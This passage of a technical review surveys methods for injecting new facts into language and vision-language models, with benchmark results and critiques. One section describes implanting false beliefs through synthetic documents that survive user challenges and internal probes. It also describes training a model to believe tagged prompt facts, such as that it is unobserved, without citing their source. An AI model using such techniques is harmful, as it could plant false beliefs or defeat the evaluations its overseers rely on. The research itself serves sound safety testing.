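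| LoRA | 15.2% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Text search | 24.1% | 37.3% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Image search | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Combined search | 40.7% | 40.1% | 41.3% | 32.8% |
| Gold context | 56.1% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 49.0% |

Text search and image search score almost the same overall but fail on different questions. A news question often describes the event, so text search can match it to a stored entry. A question about "the album in the image" fits every album in the store, so the picture is needed to identify the right one. For films, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 1.9% with text search, 39.1% with image search and 48.9% with both. Combining the two therefore improved results more than either alone, with about 70% of the gain that LLaVA-v1.5 got from gold context.

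Accuracy rose as the number of retrieved entries increased from one to five, but fell as the store grew. That drop matters in practice because a store of new facts only gets larger.

Full fine-tuning raised LLaVA-v1.5's score by 13 points but Qwen-VL-Chat's by only 4. LLaVA-v1.5's gain is similar to the gains from full fine-tuning on MMKU-Bench's unknown facts (12 points for InternVL2.5 and 13 for Qwen2.5-VL), even though the training texts were very different.

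Jiang and colleagues also tested commercial products that search the web. Perplexity AI answered 48.3% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.2%, GPT-4.1 39.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 18.2%. Perplexity's percentages for some small categories do not fit the number of questions in them, so it probably answered only a sample, and its narrow lead may not be real. With gold context, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 72.2% and GPT-4.1 75.0%, about 28 and 35 points higher than when they had to find the information themselves.

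Jiang and colleagues take the errors that remain with gold context as a sign that models use information poorly. Their examples include model outputs that appear nowhere in the passage, but the scoring probably exaggerates the problem. GPT-4.1's F1 was 83.7%, almost 9 points above its CEM, and LLaVA-v1.5's was nearly 20 points above. The prompt that produced the reference answers banned punctuation and gave "Tokyo Japan" as an example answer. Unless the scorer removes commas, an output of "Tokyo, Japan" fails CEM. MMKU-Bench has the same punctuation rule for its unknown facts, and its gold-context scores show the same gap.

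A search system also has to determine whether the entry it finds applies to the question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) proposes VICE, which stores each new fact with its picture, a short description of the picture and worked examples. VICE searches by picture and text together, then uses a small trained component to check whether the retrieved fact is relevant.

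### Facts that really change

*MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering 2,104 real facts that change over time, such as an athlete's club, a country's leader or a university's president. When asked for the current answer, GPT-4.1 gave the latest one for 28.0% of the facts and an outdated one for 53.5%. LLaVA-v1.5 gave outdated answers for only 27.5%, because 57.7% of its answers were irrelevant. These shares are approximate, since another table in the same study lists GPT-4.1's accuracy on the task as 37.6%.

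Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 34.3% of questions correctly when they were worded with "currently" and 85.0% when they included a date. The wording explains only part of this gap, because the dated questions also cover earlier years, which are easier. Still, models evidently store many dated facts without being able to identify the latest one.

Outdated passages in the prompt often misled small models. Qwen2-VL 7B gave the outdated answer 77.2% of the time with such a passage and 12.2% without one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose only from 6.0% to 10.6%.

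MINED then provided facts for an editing test on LLaVA-v1.5. FT-LLM fine-tunes part of the language model, and FT-VIS fine-tunes part of the visual side. SERAC stores facts in a memory, and a separate small model answers the questions they cover. The averages below include only the three tasks that ask directly for a fact, leaving out several others, such as questions about impossible dates, which the model should refuse to answer.

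| Method | Tested after each single fact | Tested after all facts |
|---|---|---|
| FT-LLM | 94.8% | 29.7% |
| FT-VIS | 87.9% | 9.1% |
| SERAC | 68.5% | 59.0% |

After the full set of facts, FT-LLM scored 54.0% across all nine tasks and SERAC scored 51.2%. FT-LLM's overall score was raised by its results on the two refusal tasks, where it got 99% or more, so it doesn't show how many facts FT-LLM had lost. SERAC's recall score was twice as high. If FT-LLM was trained on the facts one after another, the training order may explain much of its collapse in recall.

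MMEVOKE's editing test shows a similar reversal. With 10 facts added, LTE, which trains a model to use edits placed in its prompt, scored highest, at 62.5. With 4,000 facts added, LTE had fallen to 32.9, behind LiveEdit, which stores facts in small added modules and had dropped only from 41.8 to 37.0.

The cultural editing study found that neither fine-tuning nor memory editing kept its success rate beyond the first few successive edits. Text-side fine-tuning and DPO remained competitive. GRACE and WISE had steady average scores, but mainly because they did not change unrelated answers. By contrast, *DSCA* (2026) reports 98% success for single edits and over 95% after 1,000 successive edits, using a method that freezes the model and separates concepts into different subspaces. MMKU-Bench's sets are more than ten times that size, so the result does not yet show that the method would work on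 them.

### What raised accuracy

The clearest improvement in training came from better examples. In MMEVOKE, adding one creative restatement of each text raised full fine-tuning's CEM by 11% in relative terms, and adding one real photograph raised it by 43% on the Wikipedia entries. Mechanical changes lowered CEM. Swapping in synonyms reduced it by about 6%, and altering the images, such as by rotating them, reduced it by 47%.

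*KORE* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) expanded each MMEVOKE fact into about eight dialogue exchanges and five short-answer picture questions, along with captions and yes-or-no recognition tasks that used new photographs. LLaVA-v1.5 trained on this material reached a CEM of 30.7% and an F1 of 41.3%. When trained on the original examples, it reached a CEM of 18.0% and an F1 of 15.2% with full fine-tuning, and 15.2% and 18.3% with LoRA.

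KORE also restricts the changes LoRA can make, in a way that resembles AlphaEdit. It records the inputs X that reach each layer on 256 sample tasks and computes C = XXᵀ. It chooses LoRA's matrix A so that AC ≈ 0 and trains only B. The correction BA therefore has almost no effect on inputs like the samples, whatever values B takes.

This restriction is meant to protect old abilities and does not improve accuracy. The average of CEM and F1 was 36.0% for the full method, 38.8% without the restriction, and 14.6% without the extra examples. Ordinary rephrasing of the text, with no restriction, reached 20.3%.

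Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage over rephrasing to the structure of their examples, but the question-and-answer format may matter as much. Thousands of the new examples are picture questions with one-word or one-phrase answers, like those in the test. GPT-4o wrote both these examples and the test from the same summaries, so some training questions may closely resemble test questions. The large rise in F1 also suggests that the model learned to answer briefly as well as to recall more facts.

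KORE also did better than LoRA on other models. The same average rose from 19.6% with LoRA to 38.7% with KORE on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, and from 14.3% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. But retrieval did better than KORE on the same questions and the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, where combined search had a CEM of 40.7%, 10 points higher.

MMEVOKE, KORE, MINED and MMKU-Bench share an author, so a test by a different group is useful. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on MMEVOKE's facts and used a language model to judge the answers. Accuracy was 16.4% before training, 18.6% with LoRA, 20.1% with full-answer fine-tuning and 25.2% with KORE. The methods rank in the same order as in the earlier results, but the gains are smaller.

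Hong and colleagues' own method concentrates training on the words that carry the fact. The model first writes an answer of its own. A slowly updated copy of the model then computes the probability of each token twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without, and the difference sets the token's weight:

w = w₀ + β max(0, Δ − τ), where Δ = log p(token, with the answer) − log p(token, without it)

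Suppose the model is given a photograph of Princess Anne and says that she is wearing a green hat and was hospitalised. If giving the model the correct answer raises the probability of "hospitalised" from 2% to 60%, Δ is ln 30, or 3.4, and the word gets a large weight. "Green" is equally likely with or without the correct answer, so it gets only the minimum weight, w₀. A second loss covers names, dates and other details that the model left out. Hong and colleagues report that combining the two losses gave the highest accuracy of all the methods they compared, including KORE, without training the model to imitate whole reference answers.

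## Whether a model reasons from an injected fact and stands by it

Most of the tests so far measure whether a model can state an injected fact when asked for it more or less directly. The fact is more useful if the model also applies it to questions that do not mention it and stands by it when a user wrongly disputes it.

### Repeating a fact and using it

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the sentence "The ash warbler lives in Germany", replacing its earlier answer, Canada. A user then asks which currency to take on a trip to the country where the ash warbler lives. The answer requires both the injected fact and the older fact that Germany uses the euro. A model that can only repeat the training sentence may answer "Canadian dollars".

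Training made the word "Germany" more likely, but the answer to this question does not contain it. The model has to work out the country internally and then use it to recall the currency, and training never had it use the fact this way. Writing out the steps makes the task easier because once the model has written that the ash warbler lives in Germany, it only has to recall Germany's currency.

Several studies find a wide gap between recalling an injected fact and using it. In *MedKIT*, large gains on the injected question disappeared on open tasks. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), the best models trained further on raw text about updated facts scored below 2% on questions that required reasoning from those facts. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models it tested did significantly worse when they had to apply injected knowledge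 in broader contexts.

### Multi-hop questions about new events

Yang, Song and colleagues compared training on raw text, supervised fine-tuning and retrieval on more than 10,000 multi-hop questions about events of 2024. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of the events into 200-token pieces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every piece, with four answer options, so guessing would score 25%.

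| Model | No injection | Raw text | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The lead of supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, but both sets came from the same passages, so many test questions may have had a close counterpart in training. The supervised models also chose answers with an added output layer trained to do so, while the others had to give the highest probability to the right letter. Learning the test format probably explains much of the gain, because supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 34–46% to 78–87%, on QASC, an older set of science questions with eight options and no new events.

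Truncation may also help explain the low scores for raw text. The training passages were 1,000 tokens long, but the settings that Yang, Song and colleagues list for all their training runs cut each text off after 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models were not trained on most of the material.

Retrieval also had an advantage because each question came from one short piece of text, so a single retrieved passage could contain everything the model needed. This is easier than combining facts from separate documents. In WikiBigEdit, where multi-hop questions joined separate entries, retrieval barely beat LoRA-Merge.

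### DeepKnowledge's four levels

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, measured how the form of the training text affects what a model can do with a fact. Their benchmark, DeepKnowledge, has four levels:

- **Recall:** completing the training sentence, such as "Mercy's spouse is".
- **Extraction:** answering a reworded question, such as "Who did Mercy marry?"
- **Reasoning:** combining injected facts, for instance to say when Mercy's spouse was born.
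- **Association:** combining injected facts with older ones, for instance to say whether Mercy's spouse is older than Donald Trump.

The preprint by Xu and colleagues called the first two levels memorisation and retrieval, but neither involves searching documents.

The researchers generated 109,860 facts about invented people and places and collected 26,477 real facts that Llama 3 8B already knew. They trained the model on each new fact 20 times, using the same sentence repeated, paraphrases in varied styles, or paraphrases combined with a one-step reasoning question. Some of these questions came with only the answer and others with the reasoning written out. Half of the training material was general instructions unrelated to the facts.

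The table shows results for facts about invented subjects. In the three reasoning tests, the prompt included three worked examples with their reasoning. The bottom row gives the original model's scores on facts it had already learned.

| Training text | Recall | Extraction | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence repeated | 97.7% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
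| Paraphrases in varied styles | 93.7% | 63.7% | 43.3% | 31.3% | 25.3% |
| Paraphrases and questions with answers | 92.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 34.3% | 32.3% |
| Paraphrases and questions with reasoning | 97.3% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Facts known before training | – | – | – | 64.0% | 55.3% |

Training on repeated text produced almost perfect recall but little else, and recall fell from 97.7% to 40.3% when three example questions preceded the test sentence. Training on varied wording let the model answer many reworded questions, but multi-step questions also required training on written reasoning. That reasoning covered only single steps, so the model had extended what it learned to longer chains.

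Three-step questions were not consistently harder than two-step ones, probably because many of them ask which of two things is larger or older and name one of the two. A model can sometimes answer correctly by picking that name, so scores of 20–30% are weak evidence of reasoning.

When the training data included written reasoning, the model scored higher on updated facts (52.0% on two-step questions and 57.3% on three-step questions) than on facts about invented subjects. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model already had connections to the familiar subjects, much as Fu and colleagues suggested for pictures. More than half of the errors on invented subjects came from splitting the question into the wrong steps. Recalling the wrong fact was a more common cause of error with updated facts than with invented subjects.

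On two-step association questions, training on varied paraphrases alone reached 41–50%, about as high as training with written reasoning. On three-step questions, paraphrases alone reached 27–33%, while written reasoning raised this to 57.3% for updated facts but only to 38–39% for new ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that training with written reasoning restores the original model's level, but this is true only for the updated facts.

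Multi-step accuracy depended heavily on the proportion of general instructions in the training data. When the model was trained with written reasoning but on twice as much fact material as general material, one-step accuracy rose to 79.0% and two-step accuracy fell to zero. With the proportions reversed, the model scored about 54% on both two and three steps. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one kind of training, so the exact proportions may not carry over to others.

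### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried out synthetic document fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
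3. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them once.
4. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained LoRA matrices on them with the usual next-token loss.

One of their facts is the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A recipe, an oven manual and a bakery's safety rules can all include that temperature without defending it, so the model is trained on the fact alongside many of its consequences. To keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations, the researchers put a marker at the start of each document and excluded it from the loss.

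The variety of documents matters most for indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of prompts used to generate them. Documents from a single prompt only paraphrased the original description. A model trained on them answered direct questions about as well as one trained on documents from many prompts, but it did much worse when it had to apply the fact in a task or draw conclusions from it.

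### Comparing documents, prompts and AlphaEdit

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They compared fine-tuning on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts. A second language model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

The researchers tested whether models used the false fact by giving them practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and by asking about the fact's consequences. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents or given the fact in a system prompt usually applied it, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. AlphaEdit makes single-sentence edits, so the researchers had to split each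 description into separate claims, and supplying more versions of each claim did not consistently help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to this kind of detailed fact, which it was not designed for.

The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false fact and often argued back, while prompted models often gave it up. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because an instruction to use common sense directly conflicts with an earlier instruction in the same prompt, but a user could write such a challenge in practice.

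Longer reasoning did not usually make the model abandon the implanted facts either. Slocum and colleagues had a trained Qwen3-32B model reason for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. It switched positions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. One kind of probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified the false version as true and the true version as false for most of the facts implanted by documents or prompts. They trained a stricter probe on both implanted and ordinary facts to find any direction in the vectors that separated false from true. It detected most implanted falsehoods, including those from documents, but missed the most plausible ones.

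| Kind of false fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Model accepts it; strict probe misses all of them |
| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survives challenges; strict probe misses three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survives challenges; strict probe detects it |
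| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails under challenge; strict probe detects it |

Facts that contradict basic knowledge are the hardest to implant. The probability that the original model gave to the false option explained roughly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures. The scores for events after the training data ends need some caution, because the original model already rated many of the false versions as plausible.

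These results are encouraging for developers who want to add true facts. A real change of chief executive is much more like the cases in the first two rows of the table than the one in the last, and it does not contradict the rest of the model's knowledge.

Synthetic documents do not always have such wide effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used them to present claims about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes shifted on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Those documents were meant to change opinions as well as facts, and opinions may be harder to change.

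### One model for any fact in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any text inside a reserved prompt tag as something it already knows. They did this for safety testing, where it can help if a model believes, for example, that nobody is evaluating it.

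A training example begins with a fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. The loss is computed only on the document. Some examples use true facts, so that the model does not learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and others are ordinary conversations with an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. At test time, the researchers put a new false fact in the tag and use the model as a normal chatbot.

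They define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, they report that this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts added about 0.1.

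These figures may be slightly too high. For the same trained models, an appendix gives rates of 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 if only answers that do not mention the source count. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate after 4,000 facts was about 0.6.

A second training stage used GRPO and rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming its source. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model then came close to models trained separately on each fact. It did less well in practical tasks, where it still cited the prompt more often.

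Results here were weak for events after the model's training data ends, although these were the easiest facts to add with ordinary synthetic documents. The model knows nothing about these events, so it tends to attribute them to the prompt.

The facts also held up less well when a user challenged them. In one test, the user asks whether the fact is accurate, then objects twice, citing reliable sources. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after document training and 55% after the GRPO stage. Models trained separately on each fact did better.

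Size may be an obstacle. After only the document stage of training, on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It had mainly learned to follow the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger warn against reading too much into the scores after GRPO, because the reward is nearly the same as the belief rate. The model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag, whatever else changed. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, for example, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning.

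They therefore added a check that played no part in the reward. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into words the model is disposed to produce, and counted how many of the top ten words meant "false", "wrong" or something similar. Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained on documents averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the difference had nearly disappeared.

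This supports their interpretation but does not prove it. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so some of the drop reflects a general change in the model. Before the GRPO stage, the count did not predict which facts the model would stand by when the user objected, and afterwards it did so only moderately, with a correlation of −0.37.

### What "belief" means in these tests

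Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact if it acts as though the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues also require that the model stand by the fact when challenged and that its internal representation of the fact resemble that of genuine knowledge. Neither definition implies that the model has conscious convictions.

A model can show some signs of believing a fact but not others. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to whether this model "really" believes the law, so a developer can only ask whether it will use the law in a particular kind of situation.

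The internal evidence has similar limits. A probe may separate implanted facts from ordinary ones because of quirks in the training text rather than because the model treats them as less likely to be true. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the strict probe may have detected this difference.

Training can nevertheless separate belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as false, the documents still changed the model's ordinary answers, and the labels weakened its belief only in the obviously false facts. In another experiment, they trained the model on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend that a false fact was true. The model stopped asserting the fact once they removed those instructions, so it had apparently learned to play a role.

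The belief rate also counts a response as a failure if the model uses the fact but says where it came from, as in "according to the information provided, the bird lives in Germany". This attribution spoils safety tests that depend on the model taking the fact for granted, but it would usually be an advantage in a customer service system.

### Standing by a fact that may change

One of Sutradhar and Roger's example conversations shows why standing by an injected fact can be a fault. The tag gives 1998 as the year Netflix began, but the company started in 1997. The user objects twice that reliable sources disagree. Each time the model replies that the statement is accurate, and it finally adds that authoritative references support it. The test counts this as a success because the model kept to the injected date.

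The user's objections claim that evidence exists but don't provide any. A model that ignores them may be sensibly rejecting an unsupported claim or may be unable to accept any correction, and it gets the same score either way. A better test for updated facts would give the model both an unsupported objection and a dated report from a named source. The model should reject the objection and at least consider the report.

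The difference matters most for facts that are likely to change soon. If the ash warbler moves on to Poland, a developer who uses retrieval can replace one record. Training on synthetic documents will have spread the old habitat into the model's answers about travel, conservation rules and other related topics, and some of these may stay wrong after an update that corrects only the answer to the direct question. Implanting a fact deeply therefore makes most sense when the fact is unlikely to change, while the name of a current chief executive is better kept in a dated record outside the weights.

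## Damage to earlier knowledge and general abilities

Training a model to say that the ash warbler lives in Germany can damage its other knowledge and abilities. The model may also place a different warbler in Germany, which is a loss of nearby facts (poor locality). It may lose a fact that the developer injected last month (poor retention), or become worse at reading charts (a loss of general ability). A single update can cause all three because facts and abilities share weights.

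### How shared weights cause each loss

By the formula for ΔW, an update for one input also shifts the outputs for similar inputs. This damages nearby facts, because their vectors resemble that of the injected fact, as in the worked example of MEMIT with two birds. It also damages facts injected earlier if their vectors overlap with the new fact's. If training never returns to those earlier facts, nothing in the loss restores their answers.

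A single fact overlaps very little with an ability such as reading charts, but thousands of training examples can share a format. In MMKU-Bench, each example has a picture, a question and a statement of fact. Suppose each of 12,000 updates has a part of size 1 that is specific to its fact and points in a random direction, and a shared part of size 0.1 that always points the same way. The specific parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √12,000, or 110, while the shared parts add up to 1,200. Real updates shrink as the loss falls, so the totals would be smaller, but the largest change may still be in how the model responds to any picture with a question.

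### Eleven ability tests after MMKU-Bench

Fu and colleagues ran 11 standard benchmarks on their models before and after injection. The table gives InternVL2.5's scores, grouped by the kind of answer each test mainly requires.

| Test | Answer | Original | Full fine-tuning, updated | Full fine-tuning, unknown | LoRA, updated | LoRA, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (perception) | Yes or no | 1,688 | 499 | 1,091 | 985 | 1,515 |
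| POPE (objects not in the picture) | Yes or no | 89.6 | 49.9 | 82.9 | 56.5 | 86.6 |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions) | Yes or no | 67.9 | 34.3 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| MMBench (general) | Choice | 82.4 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| SEEDBench2 Plus (charts, maps, web pages) | Choice | 69.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Choice | 98.4 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
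| MMMU (college subjects) | Choice | 53.6 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | Short text | 88.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | Mixed | 68.9 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | Mixed | 27.3 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| MIA-Bench (complex instructions) | Free text | 81.8 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |

Updated facts did more damage than unknown facts in nearly every comparison, and LoRA usually did less damage than full fine-tuning. The preference methods did not prevent this damage. After updates, InternVL2.5's OCRBench score fell to 38.1 with CPO and 37.1 with SimPO, compared with 64.4 with full fine-tuning.

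After editing with WISE, the model scored about 1,673 on MME with updated facts and 1,671 with unknown ones, and most other scores barely changed. But WISE had hardly updated the model, since only about 6% of its outputs contained the new answers.

LoRA's advantage did not hold for Qwen2.5-VL. After updates, the model's MMBench score fell from 82.2 to 30.3 with full fine-tuning and to 9.1 with LoRA. Its ScienceQA score was 59.0 with full fine-tuning and 39.4 with LoRA. LoRA scored lower on six of the 11 tests, though it preserved far more of the MME score (1,154 against 394). Fu and colleagues ran LoRA at rank 64, the most damaging rank in the earlier QLoRA study, and at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. These results therefore compare two particular settings and do not show which method generally does less damage.

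### Were false statements to blame?

Fu and colleagues attribute the extra damage from updated facts to conflict with what the model already knew. The updated facts were invented, so the model was also trained on thousands of false statements. This could plausibly disturb a model more than learning about a new film would.

Training on new facts can cause large losses even when the facts are true. MMEVOKE's facts are real, yet Jiang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on them lowered LLaVA-v1.5's MME score from 1,866 to 957, and LoRA lowered it to 1,234. Both methods reduced the model's original scores by about 26% on average across 12 ability tests. Training on MMKU-Bench's unknown facts, which are also real, did considerable damage too.

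Conflicts with old knowledge could still explain the difference between updated and unknown facts, but the two sets also differ in size and subject. The pictures of plants, animals and buildings in the updated set may overlap more with those in the ability tests. With LoRA, InternVL2.5's OCRBench and MathVision scores also fell more after training on unknown facts than on updated ones, which a conflict with old knowledge does not explain. A fair test would train the model on true statements about the same plants and buildings.

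### Lost knowledge or lost answer formats?

The scoring rules suggest that much of the MME loss concerns how the model answers. MME asks two questions about each picture, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". A task's score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of pictures with both answers correct. Random guessing therefore scores about 75 per task (50 + 25), and always saying "yes" scores 50.

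MME has ten perception tasks and four reasoning tasks. Fu and colleagues probably counted only the perception tasks, since their models start near 1,690, which is below the score MMEVOKE reports for the much older LLaVA-v1.5. InternVL2.5 scored 499, almost the same as the 500 it would get on ten tasks by always saying "yes". A mixture of correct and unusable answers could also produce this total, but a model that had merely forgotten what things look like should have scored about 750, the expected score from guessing. InternVL2.5 also kept a score of 74.0 on MMBench, so it could still interpret many pictures.

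MMBench repeats each question with the options in different positions, and the model must be right every time to get credit. If a question has four options and the attempts are independent, a model that is right on 55% of attempts scores 9%, and one that is right on 74% scores 30%. Qwen2.5-VL's scores of 9.1 and 30.3 may therefore exaggerate how much it had lost. Its SEEDBench2 Plus score after LoRA was 20.2, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that some answers were unusable.

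MMEVOKE includes unusable answers from a fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5, which training on long summaries had trained to respond to pictures with encyclopaedic prose. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether a picture contained a snowboard and requested a single word or phrase, the model defined a snowboard. When they asked how many sections a home page linked to, with four numbers as options, it listed three sections but gave no letter, so it may well have had the information needed to answer.

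In MMEVOKE, instruction following declined the most. The MIA-Bench score fell from 66.3 to 25.3 with full fine-tuning and to 29.7 with LoRA. Jiang and colleagues argue that this loss lowers the other scores, because most of the tests require the answer to be a letter, "yes" or "no".

OCRBench helps to test that argument because it normally counts an answer as correct if the right text appears anywhere in the output, so long answers should lower the score only a little. LLaVA-v1.5 lost only 9% of its OCRBench score after full fine-tuning, compared with 49% on MME, as expected if the format was the main problem. But InternVL2.5 lost 27% on OCRBench after updates and 22% after unknown facts, so it had probably become worse at reading text in pictures.

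Other results also suggest that the format is not the full explanation. When Jiang and colleagues added three creative rewrites of each text to the training data, the MIA-Bench score was slightly lower than with ordinary full fine-tuning (23.6), but the MMBench score rose from 52.9 to 58.8 and HallusionBench from 9.3 to 16.1. MIA-Bench tests complex, layered instructions, so it is only a rough guide to whether a model can answer with one letter.

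A second language model could separate the two kinds of loss by extracting the intended choice from each long answer. Fu and colleagues scored answers with VLMEvalKit, which supports both this method and fixed matching rules, but they do not say which they used.

### Losses by method in MedKIT

*MedKIT* measured all three losses as it added its weekly batches of cancer trial results. It tested nearby facts with questions about a different disease, usually within the same group of cancers. It tested earlier injected facts by adding two cases from each batch to a pool and retesting the pool after every second batch. It measured general abilities with a separate set of tests.

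The table averages results across the five models. The first three columns give changes in points from the original model. The last two give losses relative to the original scores, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions and formats.

| Method | Nearby facts | Newly injected facts | Earlier injected facts | Knowledge and reasoning lost | Instructions and formats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
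| AlphaEdit | −37.8 | −14.5 | −18.7 | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| MEMIT | −27.3 | +11.4 | −3.3 | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| WISE | +0.3 | +8.4 | −0.4 | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| GRACE | −0.4 | +10.9 | +13.3 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| MEMOIR | +1.7 | +46.8 | +16.7 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| IKE | +1.2 | +19.3 | +2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA-Merge | −6.4 | +38.7 | +15.6 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| O-LoRA | −6.3 | +49.1 | +20.9 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| SEEKR | −4.2 | +51.0 | +30.3 | 3.5% | 4.9% |
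| Retrieval with BM25 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +1.6 | 0% | 0% |

AlphaEdit did the most damage, although its projection is meant to protect existing knowledge. This is possibly because every target answer was one of the same three labels, so the updates shared a direction and accumulated. The sampled facts that define the projection may not have covered that direction. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit had also failed the minimum locality requirement during tuning, but the researchers kept it in the comparison.

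MEMOIR lost most of its gains on earlier facts but damaged little else. *MedKIT*'s main text reports a 32-point drop, while its results for the individual models average 30. MEMOIR stores facts in columns chosen by each prompt's fingerprint. Prompts about cancer trials mention many of the same drugs and diseases, so their fingerprints may overlap enough for later facts to overwrite earlier ones.

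GRACE kept its gains because it stores each fact in a separate entry. Those gains are small here because the retention test covers more than the exact injected wording. IKE lost 17 of its 19 points even though nothing overwrote its stored examples. The search may have found older examples less often as the store grew. If so, a system can lose access to an earlier fact without any change to the model.

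Almost all the loss of nearby facts after fine-tuning occurred in one model, the medical version of Llama, which lost 21 to 31 points. The other four models stayed within 1.4 points of their original scores. The medical Llama also did worse on open comparisons of the injected facts, so it may have become worse at writing comparisons in general.

The zeros for IKE and retrieval in the last two columns rest on the assumption that an unchanged model keeps its abilities. They do not measure the effect of irrelevant passages in the prompt. For the other methods, *MedKIT* counted every decline in these columns but set every improvement to zero. Random variation therefore looks like damage, and losses of 4% or 5% may partly be noise.

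Batching also affects retention in vision-language models. When Jiang and colleagues split MMEVOKE's facts into 4, 8 or 12 parts and trained LLaVA-v1.5 on one part after another, accuracy fell as the number of parts grew, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

### What locality scores miss

*MedKIT* scored nearby facts against the true answer rather than the model's earlier one. A model therefore gains points for correcting an old mistake, even though its answer has changed. MEMOIR's average gain comes mainly from the medical Llama, which improved by 10.4 points.

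In January 2026, Liu and colleagues showed how badly such reference answers can conceal change. They injected 2,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch and compared the usual locality score, based on teacher forcing, with a direct measure of change. Their measure takes the k tokens that each version of the model considers most likely after a question and computes

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k.

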